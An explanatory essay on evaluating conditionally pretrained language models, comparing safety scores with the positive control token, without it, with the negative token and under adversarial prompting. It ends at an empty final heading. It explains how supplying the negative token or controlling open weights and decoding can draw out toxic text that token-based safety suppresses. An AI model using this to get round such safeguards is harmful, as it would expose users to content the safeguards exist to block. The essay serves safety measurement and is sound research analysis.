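# Evaluating conditionally pretrained language models with and without their control tokens

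## What is a conditionally pretrained model, and in what ways can it be scored?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in the model's fixed vocabulary. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its weights (the numbers that make up the network) to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in that text. To produce text, a program called a decoder picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

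Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. Given the first half of an insult, it tends to supply the second half, because such text usually continued that way in the training data. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable answers, often including refusals of harmful requests. Public chat systems run on instruction-tuned models. A base model hasn't been trained to treat a question as a request, so testers assess its safety by giving it the opening of a harmful text and examining how it continues.

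Standard pretraining trains a model to imitate all its training text equally, including both abusive forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Developers can filter out the abusive text, but then the model never sees any. Conditional pretraining keeps the text and labels it with control tokens. A control token is a reserved vocabulary item that developers place in the training text to mark a property of that text. It can later go into the prompt to request more text with the same property. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models with 124 million parameters (individual weights). Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a different version as one ingredient of SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Both sizes are small by present standards. Control tokens predate both papers and come from work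 on controllable text generation.

### From scores to labels

Software assigns the labels, because people can't read billions of sentences. To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier that outputs the probability that a comment is toxic. For personal information, they used a detector that counts items such as names, addresses and card numbers per character of text. For Python code, they used a checker that counts violations of the language's official style guide per character. They flipped the sign of each result to get a reward, so that higher is better. A sentence or line of code gets the positive token, "good", if its reward is at or above a threshold, and the negative token, "bad", otherwise.

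The meaning of the negative token depends on the threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which filtering a web corpus by toxicity score kept 85% of the documents at a cut-off of 0.2, 57% at 0.1, and 22% at 0.05. Korbak and colleagues list a toxicity threshold of 0.00056 for conditional training. Their reward for toxicity is never above zero, so the figure only makes sense as a toxicity probability. On that reading, a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic already counts as "bad". The negative token in that experiment therefore means something like "not among the very mildest sentences" and covers plenty of harmless text. For personal information and for code, the threshold is zero, so a single detected violation is enough for text to count as "bad".

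SafeLM's labels are based on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Maini and colleagues scored each text twice, once with a language model that follows a written rubric and once with a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score because they preferred false alarms to misses. False alarms may be common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents from another corpus that the SafeLM classifier had put in its most severe category. Of these, 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign. Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. These percentages do not carry over to SafeLM's training data, because the audit covers only the top category and tests one classifier, while SafeLM's own labels used two scorers. Still, the "unsafe" text that models in this literature learn from is text that a classifier flagged, and some of it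 may be harmless.

### Two ways to place the token

Take an invented passage of about twenty words:

> The tennis club meets on Tuesdays. Only an idiot would turn up on a Monday. Bring your own racket and water.

Under the first scheme, which Korbak and colleagues used, every sentence gets a token in front of it. In capitals, with each capitalised word standing for one vocabulary item:

> GOOD The tennis club meets on Tuesdays. BAD Only an idiot would turn up on a Monday. GOOD Bring your own racket and water.

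Earlier work had mostly put one control token at the start of each document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better. They also left a random 1% of sentences without a token so that the model would see some plain text during training.

SafeLM's scheme has one token, a harmfulness tag, and it appears only in text that the scoring has marked as unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions that make up 5% of the length of the text. If the classifier flags the tennis passage as a whole, that comes to about one tag, and it could land anywhere:

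> The tennis club meets on Tuesdays. Only an idiot would turn up on a Monday. Bring your HARM own racket and water.

The tag is a warning about the whole passage and does not identify the offending sentence. If the insult were removed and the classifier no longer flagged the passage, the training text would have no tag at all.

How closely a prompt without a control token resembles the training data depends on the tagging scheme. Pretraining with "good" and "bad" tokens leaves almost no sentences unmarked, while pretraining with harmfulness tags leaves many unmarked, most of them safe.

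### The training objective

In standard pretraining, the quantity that training pushes up is the log-likelihood of the document, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Conditional pretraining with a token before every sentence does the same for the longer sequence that includes the tokens:

L(x) = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here x is a document of n segments, xᵢ is its i-th segment (a sentence or a line of code), and cᵢ is the control token in front of that segment. π is the probability that the model assigns to the sequence in parentheses. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the sum of L(x) over all documents.

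The product rule for probabilities splits the expression into two kinds of term:

L(x) = Σᵢ [ log π(cᵢ | everything before it) + log π(xᵢ | everything before it, including cᵢ) ]

The second term, which people usually have in mind, trains the model to write text that fits the label. The first term trains the model to predict the label before the sentence exists, in effect forecasting whether the next sentence will be good. A decoder can read that forecast. This training also lets the model write control tokens on its own.

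Developers differ in how they handle control tokens that the model might generate itself. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained further models with the SafeLM tag, treating it as ordinary text for the model to predict. When grading helpfulness, they kept a separate category for answers that break off because the model has produced the tag. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) excluded the positions of their token from the training objective, so the model never learns to write it. Korbak and colleagues let the model learn to predict both tokens, then set the probability of both to zero when sampling for toxicity and personal information. A report that a model was tested with no token in the prompt therefore also has to state whether the model could generate one partway through its answer.

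### Two scores

The misalignment score is the average penalty that a classifier or rule-based scorer gives to text from the model. Korbak and colleagues computed it by drawing 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens each, scoring every sample with the reward function R, and averaging the negatives:

misalignment score = (1/K) Σₖ −R(yₖ)

where K is the number of samples and yₖ is the k-th of them. For toxicity, this is the mean toxicity probability. Lower is better.

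Detoxify scores the model's output here, and it also labelled the training data. If it misjudges some kinds of text, the model can learn those errors from the labels and the evaluation will miss them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* avoids this overlap in one of its baselines by filtering the model's output with one toxicity classifier and scoring it with another.

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful prompts to which a judge finds that the model gave a harmful answer or continuation:

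ASR = (1/m) Σᵢ J(yᵢ, pᵢ)

where m is the number of prompts, pᵢ is the i-th prompt, yᵢ is the model's response, and J is 1 if the judge counts the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The judge is usually another language model. Maini and colleagues used the one from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, which answers yes or no to the question of whether a text is an instance of a given behaviour. Its instructions exclude vague and very short instances. A model that rambles incoherently can thus get a low ASR, which is worth remembering with small base models.

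The basic misalignment score and ASR cannot be converted into each other. A mean toxicity of 0.01 could come from one very toxic sample in a hundred, or from a hundred samples that each score slightly above zero. ASR instead counts each response as a yes or a no before averaging. It also uses prompts chosen for being harmful, while the basic misalignment score uses samples generated from only a start marker, plus the positive token for the conditional model.

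An ASR also depends on how the model is run. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the response as a function of the prompt and of configuration parameters, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the sampling temperature and the decoding scheme. The paper sets two conditions for comparing ASRs. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Its example of failing the first condition is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not make that comparison valid. Comparing one model's score with the positive token to another's without it, and attributing the difference to training, looks like the same mistake.

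### Five test conditions

The control token is one more part of the configuration, and there are five common ways to deal with it in a test.

| Test condition | Who controls the token | Deployment it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator supplies the positive token (token-present score) | The evaluator in the test, the operator in use | A hosted service whose software puts the token in front of every request |
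| The prompt contains no token (token-absent score) | Nobody supplies one, though the model may write one unless the decoder blocks it | Downloaded weights in ordinary software, or a service that leaves the token out on purpose |
| The evaluator supplies the negative token | The evaluator in the test; in use, the operator or anyone else who can insert it | Internal research and stress tests, or a service after the token has leaked |
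| The decoder uses the token (token-guided decoding) | Whoever runs the decoding software; the token stays out of the prompt | A hosted service with a purpose-built decoder |
| An adversary writes some or all of the prompt (adversarial score) | The operator, if the adversary can only send text; the adversary, if he has the weights | A public chat service or programming interface in the first case, an open-weight release in the second |

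In a hosted service, the operator can hide the control token from users. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), which concerns finetuning (further training of an existing model), the switches are random-looking strings that the server adds to the system prompt without showing the user. Lee and colleagues, whose method relies on leaving the token out, assume that the provider controls both the serving software and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the tokenizer has no entry for the special token, it splits the token's name into several ordinary tokens when a user types it. Lee and colleagues exclude adversaries who have the weights from their threat model. SafeLM's weights are public, so anyone who downloads the model can choose the prompt and the decoder.

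The adversarial condition can be combined with the others. When Korbak and colleagues red-teamed their models by searching for prompts likely to draw out bad text, they put the positive token before the adversary's prompt and blocked the negative token throughout. The adversary controlled only the prompt. Letting the adversary write the token too would be a different test and might give a different result.

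Instruction tuning on unmarked conversations might weaken the meaning a token acquired in pretraining, so a base model's token score does not establish what the token does in the chat model trained from it. To help models that had learned the token keep interpreting it correctly, Maini and colleagues included some completions marked with it in their instruction data.

All five conditions apply to the same weights, but a score under one doesn't tell readers the scores under the others. The choice of condition can change which model looks best. Sam and colleagues varied how early in pretraining the safety data was introduced and tested the resulting base models under two decoders. With ordinary sampling, the models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. With SafeBeam, a decoder that drops continuations likely to lead to the harmfulness tag, introducing the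 data from the start worked better. In Korbak and colleagues, the unprompted samples, the red-teaming and the code-writing tests all begin from the positive token. Those results apply to a service that always supplies the token, and can't be used to work out how the same weights would score without it, for example when someone runs the model on a laptop.

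## What does theory predict with the token and without it?

Take the simplest case, in which every training text x is one sentence with one label, good or bad. The probability of drawing x from the training data is

p(x) = p(good) p(x | good) + p(bad) p(x | bad)

Here p(good) and p(bad) are the shares of sentences with each label, and p(x | good) is the probability of x among the sentences labeled good. This mixture identity holds however accurate the classifier is, because the identity only splits the sentences into two groups by label and adds the groups back together.

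Suppose that conditional pretraining fits these data perfectly. The model generates the label "good" with probability p(good), followed by sentence x with probability p(x | good), and likewise for "bad". If nobody supplies a token, the model generates the label itself, and software can delete it afterwards. The remaining sentences follow the right-hand side of the identity, p(x), which is the distribution of the training text without labels. Standard pretraining trains a model to fit p(x) directly. If both models fit perfectly, they therefore generate text from the same distribution when nobody supplies a token, and the expected safety gain from the labels is zero. The same argument applies to documents with many sentences, using a sum over all possible sequences of labels.

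A prompt doesn't change this. If x is now the prompt and y the continuation, then

p(y | x) = p(good | x) p(y | x, good) + p(bad | x) p(y | x, bad)

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse a language model as this kind of mixture, with well-behaved and ill-behaved parts, and note that a prompt can change the weights a lot. A prompt that opens with an insult raises p(bad | x) and makes insulting continuations more common, but in theory the increase is exactly the same as in the standard model.

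Korbak (2024) describes alignment as Bayesian inference in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, with the pretrained model as the prior and information about human preferences as the evidence. On that view, the positive token is the evidence, and running the model without it leaves only the prior.

### A worked example

Average scores mix in the same way as probabilities. In the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, the misalignment score was 0.0141 for standard pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional pretraining with the positive token. Let 0.0141 stand for the unconditional score, and assume that 10% of the text has the label "bad". The 10% is an assumption made for the sake of the example and not a figure from the experiment. If s is the score with the negative token, then

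0.0141 = 0.9 × 0.0011 + 0.1 × s

s = (0.0141 − 0.00099) / 0.1 ≈ 0.131

Given the negative token, the same conditionally pretrained model would generate text about nine times as toxic as the standard model's. Its toxicity score would be 0.0141 without any token, which would erase the entire thirteenfold improvement.

The value of s depends heavily on the assumed share of "bad" text. It is only 0.027 if the share is 50%, and 0.65 if the share is 2%. A share below about 1.3% is impossible under the identity, because s would have to exceed 1. The toxicity threshold was so low that the true share may well be above 10%, which would make the negative token milder than in the example.

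Plugging in measured scores is also a problem because Korbak and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier still, and with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the probability. Neither operation preserves the proportions of a mixture. Suppose the model can choose its own label and gives 90% to "good" and 10% to "bad". The temperature cuts "bad" to about 4%, and top-p then removes it. Every sample would begin with "good", so the token-absent score would look like the token-present score even though the model's own probability for "bad" was still 10%. A clean test of the identity requires sampling from both models at a temperature of 1 without truncation.

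### Three meanings of "without the token"

The derivation assumes that the model may emit control tokens itself. If testers allow this and delete the tokens from the output before scoring, the identity applies to their test and predicts zero gain.

Another way to test "without the token" is to leave the token out of the prompt and also block it in the decoder, so that the model has to begin a sentence with no label. A perfectly fitted model's output then depends on how the unlabelled training sentences were chosen. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled at random, so those sentences have the same distribution as the others, and theory again predicts zero gain. However, the model has to learn this distribution from only 1% of the data.

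Testing without the token can also mean using a format that was rare or absent in training. If 1% of labels are missing at random, only about one in a million runs of three sentences is entirely unlabelled, so a paragraph typed by an ordinary user is practically new to the model. If every training sentence had a label, unlabelled text had zero probability in training. How the model handles such text could not have affected its training performance, so theory gives no prediction. Korbak and colleagues found that leaving out 1% of the labels slightly improved the model's fit to text from GPT-3, a much larger model. They conjectured that text without control tokens is otherwise too unlike the training data.

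These tests are easy to confuse with one another, or with a test that does use the token. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) credit Korbak and colleagues with lower toxicity "even in unconditional generation", but the samples Korbak and colleagues measured started from the positive token.

### A missing harmfulness tag is evidence

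With SafeLM's scheme, omission is informative, because only flagged text ever gets a tag. Suppose that 10% of texts are flagged and that each token position in a flagged text has a 5% chance of a tag, the rate that Sam and colleagues give. A flagged text gets through n positions without a tag with probability 0.95ⁿ, and a safe text always does. By Bayes' rule,

P(harm | n untagged tokens) = 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9)

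The probability of harm falls from 10% to 6.2% after 10 untagged tokens, to about 0.8% after 50 and to 0.07% after 100. "Harm" here means that the scoring flagged the text. Harmful text that the scoring missed is also untagged in training, so the true probability of harm can't fall as far as the formula predicts.

That calculation ignores the prompt's wording. Suppose a 50-token prompt is plainly violent, with wording 100 times as likely in flagged text as in safe text. From the words alone, a perfectly fitted model would put the probability that the text is harmful at 92%. The missing tag multiplies the odds by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, which lowers the probability to 46%. The model therefore treats the prompt as about equally likely to be the start of a harmful text or of a safe one that happens to open with alarming words.

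The wording of a prompt cancels out the evidence from the missing tag if each token is on average about 5% more likely in flagged text than in safe text. This is a small difference, so the wording of an openly harmful prompt may well outweigh the missing tag. A long, untagged prompt of this kind is also unusual given the model's training, because only about one in 28,000 flagged texts runs for 200 tokens without a tag.

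So even in theory, a harm-only tag can make harmful continuations of an untagged prompt less likely than under standard pretraining. But a tag in the prompt identifies the text as the flagged kind, which makes harmful continuations more likely than in the standard model. The two effects cancel when averaged over tagged and untagged prompts in the proportions of the training data. They also cancel when the model starts from an empty prompt and can write the tag itself.

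If the decoder blocks the tag during generation, they no longer cancel. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes "delusions" in sequence models, in which a model wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about its task. This happens when a hidden factor influences both the actions and the observations. The classifier's decision looks like such a factor, since it is correlated with both the wording and the tags. Each token generated while the tag is blocked lengthens the untagged run, which by the formula lowers the probability of harm, even though the tags are missing only because the decoder blocks them. This mistake should shift the output towards safe text.

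### When asking for a good outcome works

The positive token is in effect a request for text with a good score. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act to collect reward, have studied such requests more closely. In return-conditioned supervised learning, a program trains on a fixed log of past behaviour. It learns to predict each action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that the episode went on to yield. The operator then enters a high return, and the program picks the actions that tend to go with it. Korbak and colleagues note the similarity to their own method.

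Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a program does with unlimited data. It follows the logged behaviour, reweighted by how well each action predicts the requested return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula. With tokens for actions and a label for the return, it becomes

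p(next token | text, good) = p(next token | text) × p(good | text, next token) / p(good | text)

Suppose a word has a probability of 1% without a token. If 90% of texts that reach this point turn out good, but only half of those that continue with this word do, the positive token lowers the word's probability to 0.56% and the negative token raises it to 5%. Weighted by 90% and 10%, these probabilities average to 1%, as the mixture identity requires.

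How close does the result come to what the operator asked for? Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall, the difference between the requested return and the average return:

shortfall ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

H is the number of steps and ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual effect. α is a lower bound on coverage, the share of logged episodes from each starting situation that earned the requested return. The bound also assumes consistency, meaning that the requested return goes down at each step by the reward just received.

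ε matters when outcomes depend on chance. In one of their examples, action A always returns 1 − ε, while action B returns 1 with probability ε and otherwise 0. If ε is 0.1 and the requested return is 1, the program always picks B, because it copies the lucky episodes in which B returned 1, and A never returned exactly 1. It averages 0.1, when A would have returned 0.9 every time. This problem mostly doesn't arise with a single sentence of text, because adding a token to a text has a deterministic result and the classifier scores the same sentence the same way each time. Chance matters again in a conversation whose score depends on what somebody else says next.

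For language models, coverage looks like the more serious worry. Good text is plentiful overall, but the condition applies to every starting situation, which here means every prompt. If web text hardly ever continues a certain threat in a harmless way, putting the positive token after that threat creates a combination that the model has rarely seen. With ε at zero and unlimited data, even slight coverage would be enough. With limited data, a second bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, on the error from imperfect training, grows in proportion to 1/α. They showed the effect by having programs learn to steer a point to a goal region surrounded by a penalty ring, using a log of random walks in which positive returns were very rare. The return-conditioned programs never achieved a positive return, but they did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal. For a conditionally pretrained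 model, this suggests that a good score with the token on ordinary text is weak evidence of how the model will respond to hostile prompts.

In text, consistency roughly corresponds to repeating the request for good text at each new sentence. In the toxicity experiment, only the first sentence had the positive token, because the decoder blocked both tokens after that. This may help explain why the samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, above the 0.00056 threshold for a good sentence. Another possible reason is that the classifier scored whole samples in the evaluation but single sentences in the training data.

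Return conditioning also has a ceiling. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, give an example with three logged episodes that earned 80, 81 and 75. A program that requests 81 repeats the second episode, although combining steps from different episodes would earn more. They therefore drop consistency and have the program estimate, at every step, the highest remaining return in the log from the current state, and request it. They prove that this does at least as well as any consistent request. A two-valued label has an even lower ceiling, because requesting "good" produces typical text from above the threshold and can't single out the best of it.

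The obvious alternative to conditioning is filtering, which means training only on the good sentences. If the classifier always gives a sentence the same label, a perfectly fitted conditional model given the positive token has the same output distribution as a perfectly fitted filtered model, so any advantage of conditioning must come from imperfect learning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that, in their setting, a filtered model learns only from the episodes that are kept, whereas a conditional model can apply what it learns from poor episodes to good ones. But conditioning requires learning a more complicated function, which may take a larger model.

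### What could make the zero-gain prediction wrong

No real model fits its data perfectly, so the prediction needs testing. Higuchi and colleagues tested it on artificial languages, using strings generated from grammars with five levels of rules and two alternatives at each level, giving 32 possible grammars. Labels showed which alternatives were in force. Half of the training strings had labels and the other half had blanks, so the models were well trained on the unlabelled format too.

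The results for average error in predicting the next symbol matched the theory. Providing labels at test time reduced the error substantially. Without labels at test time, models trained with and without them had almost the same error, at 0.7479 and 0.7483 respectively for symbols at position 50.

The models' continuations did differ, however. Given the first five symbols of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 symbols, they scored 82% and 83%, and a model trained with three labels reached 88%. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same decomposition as the prompt formula above. A model that often receives the label in training gets worse at inferring it from a short prompt, but better at continuing the string once it has inferred it. Models with equal average error can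 therefore behave differently on a given prompt. The experiment measured grammar, so it is unclear whether a safety score would go up or down.

Limited capacity is another possible cause, because a small network can't fit all of its data and labels can change which parts it fits well. Higuchi and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a special token marking junk documents let a model use its capacity more efficiently. If labels have a similar effect on toxic text, the labelled and standard models will make different errors, and their scores without a token may also differ.

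The network also uses the same weights for labelled and unlabelled sentences, so what it learns about writing after "good" can affect how it continues sentences with no label. Since "good" may be by far the more common label, this could plausibly make unlabelled output safer. But what the network learns after "bad" can affect unlabelled output too. Sam and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their models' final-layer activations and found that safe and harmful text were easier to separate when the safety data was introduced earlier, especially when the data included the tag. This shows that the network represents the distinction more clearly, which would help it both to avoid harmful text and to continue it.

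Their models, like SafeLM, also trained on rewritten versions of harmful texts and on refusals. This data changes p(x), so even without the token, such a model can be safer than a standard one, and the mixture identity would still hold. The zero-gain prediction is only about labels, so testing it requires a comparison model trained on the same rewritten text and refusals, with only the tag left out.

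## What do the reported gains mean when the positive token is supplied?

Korbak and colleagues trained a standard and a conditional model on the same documents, with the same architecture, learning rate and batch size, so that only the labels differed. At test time, though, they gave the positive token to the conditional model but not to the standard model, which has no such token in its vocabulary. The published gain therefore combines the labels' effect on the weights with the token's effect on the output.

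### The 2023 experiment

All the models had 124 million parameters, the same as OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. The experiment measured capability by comparison with GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the amount that research on scaling recommended for a model that size. The models for toxicity and personal information trained on text from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public text collection, and those for code trained on 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

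A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether the results would change for models with billions of parameters. Korbak and colleagues replied that they weren't sure, but that the steady improvement with more data was perhaps weak evidence that larger models would benefit too. Their paper mentions one early follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, which had control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data and still did well on toxicity. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two tokens with 844 descriptive features, which enter the model through a channel separate from the text.

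The 2023 experiment compared standard pretraining with conditional training and four other objectives that use the reward. Filtering drops documents whose average reward is too low. Unlikelihood training treats acceptable sentences as usual but lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones. Reward-weighted regression gives sentences with a higher reward more influence on the weights, and advantage-weighted regression bases that influence on how far the reward exceeds the model's estimate of it. Only conditional training needs a control token in the prompt, so the published scores for the other four already describe use without one.

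### What the decoder did

For the main scores, the conditional model generated samples without a text prompt, starting each one from the end-of-text token (the marker between documents) followed by "good". For toxicity and personal information, the decoder then blocked both control tokens, so the rest of the sample, perhaps five sentences, had no further label. For Python, the decoder blocked only "bad", so the model could write "good" before each new line, and software removed these tokens before scoring. Since nearly every line in the training data had a label, the model would presumably write "good" before most lines, repeating the request each time. That makes the token-present condition stronger for code than for toxicity.

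The other sampling settings were the same for all models. On toxicity, the misalignment score fell 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Summed over all 4,096 samples, total toxicity fell from about 58 to 4.5. If all of it came from samples that scored close to 1, the number of bad samples would have fallen from about 58 to four or five. A count that small is noisy, but the gap is much too large for noise to explain.

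The worst samples improved along with the average. Korbak and colleagues measured the expected highest score in a batch of 25 samples, and the best methods also reduced it by about an order of magnitude. The conditional model's toxicity score was still falling when training ended. Its samples were somewhat less varied than the standard model's, which is unsurprising if "good" applies to only a narrow part of the training text.

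Korbak and colleagues chose the threshold between "good" and "bad" by comparing misalignment scores and a measure of capability, both taken from tests with the positive token. This tuned the model for use with the token. A different threshold might work better without it.

Korbak and colleagues say they left 1% of sentences unlabelled because this improved the fit to GPT-3's text, and they report a negligible increase in misalignment. This wasn't meant to prepare the model for use without tokens either. The missing labels probably helped with the toxicity samples too, since the second and later sentences of those samples are also unlabelled.

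### Capability, also with the token

A model can get a low toxicity score by producing dull or broken text, so Korbak and colleagues needed to show that the conditional model could still do useful things. Their main measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3. It is the average gap between the log-probability that GPT-3 gives to its own text and the log-probability that the tested model gives to the same text:

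KL ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log [ p(xₙ) / π(xₙ | good) ]

Here xₙ is one of N = 4,096 samples from GPT-3, p is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to it, and π is the tested model. Lower values mean the tested model is closer to GPT-3. "Good" in the formula applies to the conditional model, which received the positive token before every sample. For Python, the samples came from Codex, a 12-billion-parameter code model, and the conditional model also received the token between lines of code.

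The main chart plots misalignment against KL, so both of its axes describe the conditional model with the token. On toxicity, no other objective did better on either axis. On personal information and Python, conditional training was among the best available trade-offs. The other capability tests treated the token in different ways:

| Measure | Control token for the conditional model | Conditional compared with standard pretraining |
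|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, toxicity | "Good" once at the start, both tokens blocked afterwards | 0.0011 against 0.0141 |
| Misalignment, personal information | The same | Lower, at 0.0013 |
| Misalignment, Python style | "Good" at the start, and the model may write it before each line | Lower, though filtering did better still |
| KL from GPT-3 or Codex | "Good" before each sample, and between lines for code | A small cost for the drop in misalignment |
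| HumanEval (writing Python that passes tests) | "Good" at the start, both tokens blocked afterwards | Worse |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | The paper doesn't say | Slightly more accurate |
| GLUE (language understanding, after finetuning) | The paper mentions none | 71.4 against 72.1 for the toxicity models, 72.5 against 72.1 for the personal-information models |

When the token is present, KL can penalise a model for following it. A model that followed "good" perfectly would give zero probability to any opening sentence that the classifier would label "bad". GPT-3 imitates web text, and the toxicity threshold is so strict that many of its harmless sentences would be labelled "bad". A single such sentence would make the KL infinite, the worst possible capability score. Korbak and colleagues caution that KL favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. Part of the conditional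 model's KL may therefore come from following the token rather than from a loss of ability. The same weights could well come closer to GPT-3 without the token, but the paper doesn't report that figure.

On HumanEval, the decoder blocked the "good" token after the start, although it had allowed the token in the style evaluation. The model had to write every line after the first without it, a format that was rare in its training data, and this may have lowered its accuracy somewhat. This can't fully explain the model's shortfall against standard pretraining, because the objectives that use no tokens mostly fell short too.

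For GLUE, Korbak and colleagues added a new output layer to each pretrained model and finetuned it separately on each of eight classification tasks. The model never generated any text, so the scores don't measure how safely it writes, with or without the token. A network with random initial weights averaged 53.4 after the same finetuning, which makes a half-point difference between pretrained models look small. That small difference is good evidence that training on labelled text left the network's general knowledge of language intact.

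### Filtering needs no token

Filtering is the most useful comparison here because its scores don't depend on users supplying a control token. It came first or second on misalignment in all three tasks. On Python, it beat conditional training on style, did at least as well on HumanEval, and was the only objective to match standard pretraining when each problem allowed 100 attempts. However, it had the largest KL of all the methods on both Python and personal information. On this evidence, a developer releasing a small Python model without control over how people prompted it would have had good reason to prefer filtering.

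On toxicity, conditional training won. But the two models differed in more than the use of a token. Filtering worked on whole documents, so a harsh sentence could survive in an otherwise mild document. In the forum discussion, Korbak and colleagues wrote that filtering kept the best 25% of documents, which the model then went through about four times to use up its training budget. They also wrote that "good" marked only about the safest 5% of sentences. (The exact share for filtering is a little uncertain, since the list of released models in the code repository of Korbak and colleagues calls the filtered ones "filtering median", which may mean a cut at half the documents.)

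The conditional model was therefore prompted for much milder text than the filtered model was trained on, which may account for some of its lead on toxicity. The comparison is fair as a test of two tuned recipes, but it can't establish how much better conditioning is than filtering at the same level of strictness. There is still a practical argument for conditioning. A model trained only on the 5% of text that passed the filter would have had to repeat that text about twenty times, while conditional training can use the same threshold and still learn from all the text below it.

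An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued training the pretrained GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents. In one version, they put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token at the start of a random sample of the documents, then put "nontoxic" before every test prompt. In another, they trained only on non-toxic documents, without a token. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and counted how often a commercial detector classified at least one as toxic.

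With harmless prompts, this happened 48% of the time for plain GPT-2, 44% with the token and 23% after training on non-toxic text. With toxic prompts, the figures were 88%, 84% and 59%. The token lowered the rate by only 4 percentage points in each case, much less than training on non-toxic text, which uses no token.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Gehman and colleagues introduced the token only after normal pretraining, and they labelled whole documents, which Korbak and colleagues later found less effective than labelling sentences. Gehman and colleagues' 2020 result still shows that using a control token isn't automatically better than choosing the training data. They also measured it with the token present, so it doesn't show how the labelled model would behave with a plain prompt either.

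### Which part of the gain belongs to the weights?

The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 is the sum of two differences:

total gain = (standard − conditional without token) + (conditional without token − conditional with token)

The first bracket is the effect of training with labels, and the second is the effect of supplying the token. They sum to 0.0130. If the conditional model scored 0.0141 without a token, as the theory for a perfectly fitted model predicts, the token would account for the entire gain. If it scored 0.0050, training would account for 0.0091 and the token for 0.0039. It might also score worse than the standard model, which would mean that training with labels hurt performance and the token more than offset the loss.

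The split hardly matters to an operator who puts the token in front of every request. That operator is choosing between a model with a token and a model without one, and the experiment tests that choice directly and rather convincingly, at least for small models and for toxicity as Detoxify measures it. The paper's red-teaming results also favour the conditional model, again with the token in place. But someone who downloads the weights and types an ordinary prompt is using the conditional model without the token, and the paper's text and tables give no score for that case or for the negative token.

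The released files don't fill the gap. The toxicity model's Hugging Face page, *hungry_saha*, gives the full configuration, which names the control tokens "aligned" and "misaligned". It lists two kinds of generation test, one with no text prompt and one with difficult prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Both supply the positive token, and so does the comparison with GPT-3. A setting for the difficult prompts suggests that the token came after the prompt, directly before the continuation. The configuration sets 2,048 samples per test, but the paper reports 4,096, so the published averages may come from a separate run.

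In the forum discussion, a commenter asked whether anyone had tried the model in "bad" mode. Korbak and colleagues replied that they had and that it "tends to generate toxic text", but they gave no score. They added that the "bad" label covered about 95% of sentences and so was "not bad all the time". The 95% presumably refers to toxicity, because in the other two tasks every sentence or line without a detected violation counted as "good".

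That share changes the worked example in the previous section, which assumed that 10% of the text was "bad". With 95%, and with the same caveat about mixing scores from a truncated sampler, the score s for the negative token follows from

0.0141 = 0.05 × 0.0011 + 0.95 × s

s ≈ 0.0148

This score is barely above the standard model's. On this reading, the model produces ordinary web text when given "bad" and unusually mild text when given "good". That is hard to reconcile with the description of a model that "tends to generate toxic text", unless the remark only means that toxic samples were easy to find. A published score for the negative token would show whether this reading is correct.

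The 95% also matters if nobody supplies a token and the decoder allows the model to generate one. Suppose the model gives "bad" a probability of 95% at the start of a text and "good" 5%. With the paper's sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 raises "bad" to about 98.5% and a top-p of 0.9 then removes "good", so every text would begin with "bad".

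## How safe is the model when no token is given?

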